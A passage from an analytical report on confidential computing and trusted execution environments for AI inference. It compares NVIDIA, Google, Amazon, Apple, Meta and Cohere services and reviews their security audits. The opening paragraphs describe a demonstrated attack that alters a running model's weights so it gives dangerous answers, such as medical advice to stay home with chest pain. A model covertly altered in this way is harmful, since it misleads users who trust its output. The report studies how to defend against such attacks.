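These methods check software before it starts, but a model can also be altered while it is running. In October 2026, Eclypsium and NVIDIA demonstrated this by remotely tampering with a running model's weights. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026) announced the collaboration for Eclypsium. *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026) reports that one altered model gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan, and another advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. Eclypsium said that such an attack could take less than a minute and that users wouldn't notice.

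Checking a model's file wouldn't reveal an attack that changes the weights of the running model. *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (International Business Times, 2026) quotes Eclypsium, which calls this an "integrity gap" between the model that the owner verified and the one that is producing answers. A small change could be hard to spot in the answers too. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) quotes the example of a coding model that becomes slightly more likely to choose an unsafe software library.

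The attacker must first gain high privileges on the server. Geller reports that the host, with its operating system and graphics drivers, is the easiest target. Confidential computing should stop such an attacker, because the GPU's firewalls prevent the host from writing to protected memory. NVIDIA likewise told reporters that strong memory access protections block this route. Its reply suggests that the demonstration ran without these protections. If so, the result is little evidence of whether confidential mode works, but it is a good reason for operators to switch that mode on.

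Confidential mode wouldn't stop an attacker who had taken over the virtual machine's kernel or the GPU's firmware. The serving program could look for tampering by rehashing the weights every minute or so, but an attacker who controlled the kernel could fake the result. On a B200, reading 140 gigabytes from memory takes about 18 milliseconds, so the check might add little overhead even if the hashing took several times as long.

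Eclypsium and NVIDIA both benefit from publicity about this threat. Eclypsium sells hardware and firmware checks to AI data centres and belongs to NVIDIA's start-up programme, while NVIDIA sells the protected GPUs and had just announced a new security platform. Two independent hardware security experts reportedly endorsed the findings. The basic mechanism is plausible without their endorsement, but the companies' interests are a reason for caution about how likely such attacks are.

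### Should chip firmware be secret?

NVIDIA has reasons to keep its firmware closed. The code may show competitors how its chips manage memory and schedule work, and some of it may belong to other companies. Secrecy also slows attackers down, because working out a security processor's behaviour from its binary takes more time and skill than reading commented source code. If NVIDIA published everything at once, attackers might find flaws faster than operators could install the fixes.

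That last advantage is weakest against the attackers who matter most for model weights. A state can pay people to analyse binaries for years, or it can steal the source code. Lapsus$, an extortion group whose members included teenagers, broke into NVIDIA in 2022 and leaked some of its source code. Secrecy also obstructs researchers like Gu and colleagues, who report what they find. Cryptographers have long assumed that an attacker knows everything about a system except its keys, and a TEE that depends on secret firmware would fail that standard.

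Publishing the firmware's source code wouldn't let anyone install a modified version, because the GPU would still accept only code that NVIDIA had signed. It would make attestation more informative. The GPU already reports hashes of its firmware, and with a reproducible build, a researcher could match each hash to code that anyone can read. CPU makers have already done some of this. Intel publishes the source of its TDX module and AMD has released source code for its SEV firmware, and neither seems to have lost business as a result.

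NVIDIA could get most of the security benefit of publishing its firmware without publishing all of it. It could begin with the code that starts the chip, sets up the protected memory and signs attestation reports, and keep the code that makes its GPUs fast private. It could also let more outsiders inspect the rest privately. Google's engineers reviewed TDX with access to Intel's source code and found ten flaws, which Intel fixed before general release. A private review would suit an AI company that can send its own experts, but a person using a chat app would have to trust the reviewers.

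## Products and services at the end of 2026

By the end of 2026, companies were selling private AI services built either on accelerators with their own TEE, such as NVIDIA's recent GPUs, or on ordinary accelerators attached to a CPU with a TEE.

Relying on the CPU's TEE alone offers little protection against a hostile operator. An accelerator that can't decrypt must receive prompts and weights in plaintext, so the hypervisor or a PCIe interposer can read them in transit. The host can also read the accelerator's memory. The accelerator can't sign an attestation report either, so the customer can't verify what firmware it runs or whether the chip is genuine.

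Customers who use an unprotected accelerator have to trust the host's software. The trusted computing base grows to include the hypervisor, the accelerator's firmware and the tools the operator uses to manage both. A company that designs its own servers can keep this software small, remove remote logins and let auditors read the code. Amazon and Google do something like this with their own chips. They avoid the overhead of bounce buffers, but their customers have to rely more on the companies' engineering and internal rules.

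### NVIDIA's products from Hopper to Rubin

NVIDIA opened the H100's confidential mode to selected customers in July 2023 and announced general access in April 2024, according to NVIDIA's *Confidential Compute*. Later releases covered more GPUs at once.

| Hardware | What the TEE covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | One GPU | General access announced April 2024 |
| H100 and H200 servers | Eight GPUs, with NVLink unencrypted | Released April 2025 |
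| B200 | One GPU | Released August 2025 |
| B200 and B300 servers | Several GPUs | Supported |
| Grace Blackwell NVL72 | Unclear | Support announced October 2026 |
| Rubin NVL8 servers with Intel or AMD CPUs | Unclear | Support announced October 2026 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs | Announced January 2026 |

The products in the first four rows are available, and outsiders have tested several of them. For the last three rows, the public evidence is mostly announcements.

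Software support arrives at different times for different hardware. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*, which covers Kubernetes containers, lists Hopper and Blackwell GPUs but neither Rubin nor Grace Blackwell. It also requires every GPU in a server to use confidential mode and belong to the same virtual machine, so a provider can't protect some of the GPUs for one customer and rent out the rest as usual. Red Hat declared confidential containers on OpenShift, its version of Kubernetes, ready for production on CPUs, but in the same release offered them with NVIDIA GPUs only as a technology preview.

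### Confidential Bare Metal

On 21 October 2026, NVIDIA launched Confidential Bare Metal, which lets AI developers run sensitive work on dedicated servers in other companies' data centres. "Bare metal" means that the customer's operating system runs directly on the server, with no hypervisor beneath it. Jiemian News (2026), in *英伟达扩展机密计算服务*, reported that NVIDIA now offers three ways to deploy its technology:

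| Version | What the customer protects | Who manages the layer beneath |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential Virtual Machines | A whole virtual machine | The operator, through a hypervisor |
| Confidential Containers | A pod, Kubernetes' unit of one or more containers | The operator, through Kubernetes and a hypervisor |
| Confidential Bare Metal | A whole server | Nobody; the customer runs the server's software |

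The virtual-machine and container versions suit companies that want to protect existing applications without rebuilding them. NVIDIA aims the bare-metal version at frontier AI developers, who already rent entire servers and want to choose their own software. This version also has no hypervisor, which an attacker could otherwise use against the customer. But the customer has to manage the whole machine, and a flaw anywhere in its operating system could expose the weights.

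NVIDIA says that bare metal keeps the infrastructure provider "outside the trusted boundary", but doesn't explain on its product page what protects the CPU's memory. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect virtual machines, which a bare-metal server may not run. NVIDIA's Grace CPU has neither technology, so support for Grace Blackwell racks probably depends on the bare-metal version. If NVIDIA relies on a checked start-up and the server's normal memory encryption, customers need to know how well these resist a technician with an interposer.

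Bare metal also protects chat users less than it protects model developers. It is meant to stop a cloud company from reading a developer's weights, but the developer controls the server and could read every prompt.

The number of customers using the new version is unclear. The AI company Cohere plans to add it to its private inference service, and Google Cloud has extended support to its A4X Max machines, which use Grace Blackwell racks. Jiemian News lists CoreWeave, Microsoft Azure, Nebius and Nscale as clouds that support NVIDIA's confidential computing, but they may not all offer the bare-metal version.

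### AMD, Intel and Huawei

AMD and Intel make the CPU TEEs that NVIDIA's confidential virtual machines depend on, but it is less clear what they offer on their own accelerators. VentureBeat contrasts NVIDIA's Rubin rack with AMD's competing Helios rack, which has 31 terabytes of HBM4, and describes AMD as prioritizing open standards. These details don't establish whether AMD's accelerators isolate their memory from the host or sign attestation reports. AMD's server CPUs support TDISP, so an AMD accelerator that also supported it could join a confidential virtual machine without bounce buffers.

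Whether Intel's own Gaudi accelerators have a protected mode is also an open question.

In 2024, Huawei researchers published Ascend-CC, a design for the company's Ascend accelerators. It encrypts the model as well as the data and, unlike NVIDIA's design, doesn't require a TEE in the host's CPU. That would be attractive after TEE.fail, because a forged CPU report would no longer matter. The paper reports little overhead in tests with Llama models. Ascend-CC is a research prototype, and it is unclear whether Huawei's customers can buy this protection.

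### Google's TPUs

Google uses its own accelerators, TPUs, for Private AI Compute, a service that runs Gemini models on data from people's phones. According to Google's *Private AI Compute*, the service supports Magic Cue suggestions on the Pixel 10 and summaries in the Recorder app. The design combines a commercial CPU TEE with Google's own protections for the TPU.

A phone sends its encrypted request through a relay run by Cloudflare or Fastly, which hides the phone's IP address from Google. The request then reaches a front-end server running in an AMD SEV-SNP virtual machine. Other protected CPU servers choose a TPU and check the answer against Google's policies. The servers encrypt their traffic to one another, and each must pass attestation before joining.

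Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes the system the TPUs run on as a "hardened TPU platform". Only approved software can run there, nobody can open a command line, and Google's Titan security chip checks the software from start-up. Google says the platform has properties "comparable to a typical TEE". Since the sixth generation, Trillium, some of the security hardware has extended to the TPU itself. But Google has published far less about how this hardware works than researchers know about the H100, so outsiders can't judge whether the platform is comparable to a TEE.

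*Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) summarises a 100-person-day review of the system by the security firm NCC Group. The review covered the system's architecture, including the TPU platform, and the code of selected components, but left out the AMD-based platform. The auditors found 11 issues and rated three as medium risk, four as low and four as informational. None was a direct way to read prompts. One medium-risk issue was that Google might identify a user by matching the time a phone requested access with the time a query arrived. Google says the number of simultaneous users makes this difficult.

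The auditors mainly concluded that users' data had strong protection against a rogue employee, but that Google "as a whole organization" could still expose it. Every server relies on a central system called Borg Prime to confirm that the other servers run approved software. If Google made Borg Prime approve a modified front end, that front end could copy every prompt.

Anderson and colleagues consider Google's power unavoidable because whoever designs an inference chip could build in a way to leak data. This is true of the TPU but doesn't justify the reliance on Borg Prime. Google would have to plan a hidden leak in a chip long before using it, whereas a false approval could take effect the same day. If phones verified reports signed by the hardware directly, Google couldn't expose prompts merely by issuing a false approval.

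Google publishes the hashes of the service's programs in a public ledger, but at the time of the audit, only Google and auditors with access to its internal systems could check whether the running programs were genuine. Even the auditors sometimes had to rely on Google. For example, they confirmed that the programs didn't save their memory after a crash by watching a Google employee demonstrate it over a shared screen. Google planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence in a later release.

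### Amazon's Nitro

Amazon rents out its own accelerators, Trainium and Inferentia, in servers built on its Nitro system. Nitro moves networking, storage and management onto separate cards and leaves only a small hypervisor on the main processor. Amazon says its staff cannot log in to these servers or read customers' memory. Customers don't have to change their software, and the same protection covers servers with NVIDIA GPUs.

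Amazon controls the Nitro hypervisor, so Nitro blocks access by Amazon's employees but not by the company itself, which could get in through a malicious update to the hypervisor or the Nitro cards. SEV-SNP and TDX are designed to prevent such access.

Amazon also sells Nitro Enclaves, small virtual machines with no storage or network connection of their own. An enclave can prove what software it runs, a process called attestation, before Amazon's key service releases a decryption key to it. Amazon designed enclaves for CPU work, such as processing payment details, and they can't normally use an accelerator. In 2025, Amazon extended attestation to complete virtual machines, including those with accelerators. A model owner can now refuse to release weights to unapproved software on a Trainium server, but the attestation still comes from Amazon's hardware. Customers who trust Amazon but worry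 about their own administrators benefit most.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple built the first version of Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, entirely on its own chips. Its servers run a cut-down version of the operating system on Apple's phones and Macs, with no remote command line and no general-purpose logging. The CPU and GPU are parts of one chip, so prompts don't cross a PCIe link between them. The server deletes the user's data after answering. An iPhone encrypts its request only to servers whose attested software appears in a public log, and Apple publishes that software for researchers to inspect.

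Apple both makes the chips and operates the servers, as Google does with its TPUs. But with Apple, each iPhone checks the server's evidence itself, and anyone can examine the published software. Users still have to trust Apple's chips, but Apple couldn't secretly connect one person to a server running different software unless it also subverted the hardware or the phone's checks.

In June 2026, Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for its most demanding models. The new servers use NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, Intel CPUs with TDX and Google's Titan chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes several additions to standard confidential computing. Apple doesn't assume that the TEE will block every attack from the host, so the host's software must meet the same rules as the software inside. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) describes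 that software as open source. The keys that decrypt requests are kept in a separate confidential virtual machine that accepts no outside input, and a dedicated process handles each request when it first arrives.

Two of the additions respond to the weaknesses that TEE.fail exposed. Apple keeps a public, append-only record of every server in the service, so a key extracted from some other Intel machine shouldn't work. For parts that could leak user data, the evidence must also come from at least two independent manufacturers, so an attacker who forged Intel's report would still need a matching report from another company's chip. Someone who tampered with a registered server might still get past these protections.

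Apple announced that the full set of protections would arrive gradually during the summer preview. It promised to publish all the programs, give researchers access to live servers in a special mode, and update its security guide later in the year. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) quotes Apple's claim that nobody had combined these technologies into a complete service of this kind. The claim seems fair if it refers to the whole combination, though Meta was already running private inference on confidential GPUs.

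### Meta's Private Processing

Meta uses Private Processing to summarise WhatsApp messages and suggest replies. These features need a server to read messages that WhatsApp normally encrypts from one phone to another. Meta promised in *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) that not even Meta or WhatsApp would be able to read the messages.

Meta's service runs on AMD CPUs with SEV-SNP and NVIDIA's confidential GPUs, and uses an outside relay to hide the user's identity. According to heise online's *Writing Help*, Meta keeps messages in memory only while it processes them. Meta operates the servers but doesn't make the chips, so it would need a flaw or another company's help to defeat the hardware's protections.

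Two firms audited the service. NCC Group (2025) reviewed the attestation, virtual machines, GPU settings and logging, mainly by reading source code. It also checked the proofs Meta uses to publish its software images and the model's instructions. The work took 115 person-days, according to CyberInsider's *WhatsApp's AI system passes security audit but with asterisks*, which described the result as favourable but with some critical dependencies.

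The second firm, Trail of Bits, found more serious problems. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues, of which eight were high severity, four medium, four low and 12 informational. In one high-severity issue, attestation didn't guarantee that reports were fresh, so an attacker who had once stolen the key behind a valid report might have been able to keep using that report to pose as a protected server. Another issue involved replacing the service's encryption keys. If Meta gave one person a different key from everyone else, it could recognise that person's requests despite the relay.

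Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) says the high-severity issues in WhatsApp's Private Processing could have let attackers bypass its privacy guarantees. CyberInsider's *WhatsApp Private Inference pre-launch audit uncovered critical flaws* (2026) reports that Meta dealt with all 28 issues before release. Sardar's later study of flaws in attested TLS named Private Processing among the affected systems.

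Meta's two auditors reported a total of 49 issues, compared with 11 at Google. The audits examined different components, and Meta's covered the confidential virtual machines that Google's left out, so the higher count doesn't mean that Meta's system is less secure. The audits show that a service can have many security issues even if AMD's and NVIDIA's chips work as intended.

### Cohere's Model Vault

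Cohere, a Canadian AI company that sells mainly to businesses, launched an encrypted version of its Model Vault service on 16 September 2026. Each customer gets a dedicated deployment at no extra charge. It runs in a confidential virtual machine with an NVIDIA GPU, and Cohere says that neither it nor the cloud company can read the prompts. Cohere's *Supported models* shows that every model in the service fits on one H100, so Cohere doesn't need to protect traffic between GPUs. For the same reason, the service provides little evidence about the security of larger models. The encrypted version was available only in the United States at launch.

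Customers run a proxy, a small program on their own side that checks the server before sending it data. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* explains that the method depends on the server's CPU. With an AMD CPU, the proxy sends a nonce and checks the evidence itself, but uses NVIDIA's service for the GPU. With an Intel CPU, Intel checks the evidence and issues a signed token.

On AMD, the customer doesn't have to trust Intel's judgment, but an auditor can't verify the proxy's record later because the proxy signs it with a temporary key, according to Cohere. With Intel's signed token, an auditor has something to check, but the proxy doesn't send its own nonce to the server and relies instead on the token expiring within a few minutes, according to Cohere's *Verifying deployment*.

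At launch, Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference so even Cohere cannot see*, quoted a Cohere director as saying that every inference returns an attestation report, but found it unclear whether the check happened on every request or only at start-up. On Intel machines, the answer seems to be somewhere in between, since Intel repeats the check every few minutes and many requests can rely on the same token.

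Cohere's *Security Model* excludes invasive probing of chips, power measurements, and the timing and size of messages from its protections. It notes that the operator can shut the service down and lists Intel's attestation service as something customers have to trust.

The biggest gap at launch was the missing source code, without which customers couldn't check whether the approved software recorded prompts. Cohere plans to publish the complete serving software so that independent auditors can check this.

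### Renting the hardware directly

Microsoft and Google also rent confidential virtual machines with GPUs to customers who want to build their own service. Microsoft's version, generally available since 2024, pairs an AMD CPU with one H100. Google offers the H100 with Intel's TDX, the set-up that CENSUS and Wang et al. tested. Google's newer Confidential G4 was still in preview in July 2026, according to InfoQ.

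These products are meant to keep the cloud company's staff and software from accessing customers' data, and customers can request attestation reports from the CPU and GPU. But the customer has to write the program, verify the reports and manage the keys, and an audit of the cloud platform wouldn't cover mistakes in any of these. The person whose data is being processed may have no direct relationship with the cloud company. A patient using a hospital's chatbot, for instance, depends on the hospital to check the reports.

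The ready-made services differ mainly in who could still get at the data and how much an outsider can check:

| Service | Accelerator | Who could still defeat the protection | What outsiders can check | Published audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private AI Compute | Google TPU | Google as an organisation | Hashes of programs; the rest needs Google's permission | 11 issues |
| Private Cloud Compute, Apple's servers | Apple chips | Apple, by subverting its chips or phones | Published programs, public log | Open to researchers |
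| Private Cloud Compute, Google Cloud | NVIDIA Blackwell | Several chip makers acting together, or someone tampering with a listed server | Programs and server record, introduced in stages | Research programme promised |
| Private Processing | NVIDIA GPU | AMD or NVIDIA, or someone with physical access | Attestation and published software records | 49 issues in two audits |
| Model Vault, encrypted version | NVIDIA H100 | Chip makers, or someone with physical access | CPU and GPU reports; source code planned | Unclear |

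The third column assumes that the software works correctly. A bug in the serving program could expose prompts in any of these systems.

### Do frontier labs protect their own weights this way?

All of these services were built mainly to protect users' data. The clearest public examples of protecting a frontier lab's weights involve copies that the lab places on a customer's premises. Google offers Gemini on companies' own Blackwell servers, where IT-Online reports that confidential computing protects both the customer's prompts and Google's model. NVIDIA says that SpaceXAI, which develops the Grok models, uses the same technology to protect its weights on Dell servers.

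NVIDIA has published a design in which the lab releases the key to the model weights only after attestation, and the customer decides what inputs the system receives, where its outputs go and what it may log.

This doesn't show that the labs protect the main copies of their weights in the same way. Google runs Gemini on hardened TPUs for Private AI Compute, but it says the purpose is to protect users' data and doesn't claim that the design hides the weights from its own staff. OpenAI called in 2024 for TEEs on accelerators so that weights would stay encrypted until they reached the chip, and Anthropic published its design with Pattern Labs the following year. It is unclear whether either company now protects its production weights with such a system. A lab might keep such protections secret, so a lack of announcements is weak evidence that nobody uses them.

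A lab that wanted to protect every copy of its model's weights would have to secure several kinds of chip. Anthropic, for example, runs Claude on NVIDIA GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, each with its own form of isolation and attestation. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* (elsiejang1) points out that the weights are only as secure as the least secure chip and data centre that hold them. Adding Confidential Bare Metal to the NVIDIA servers would protect the copies there, but a thief could try to steal the same weights from another company's chips.
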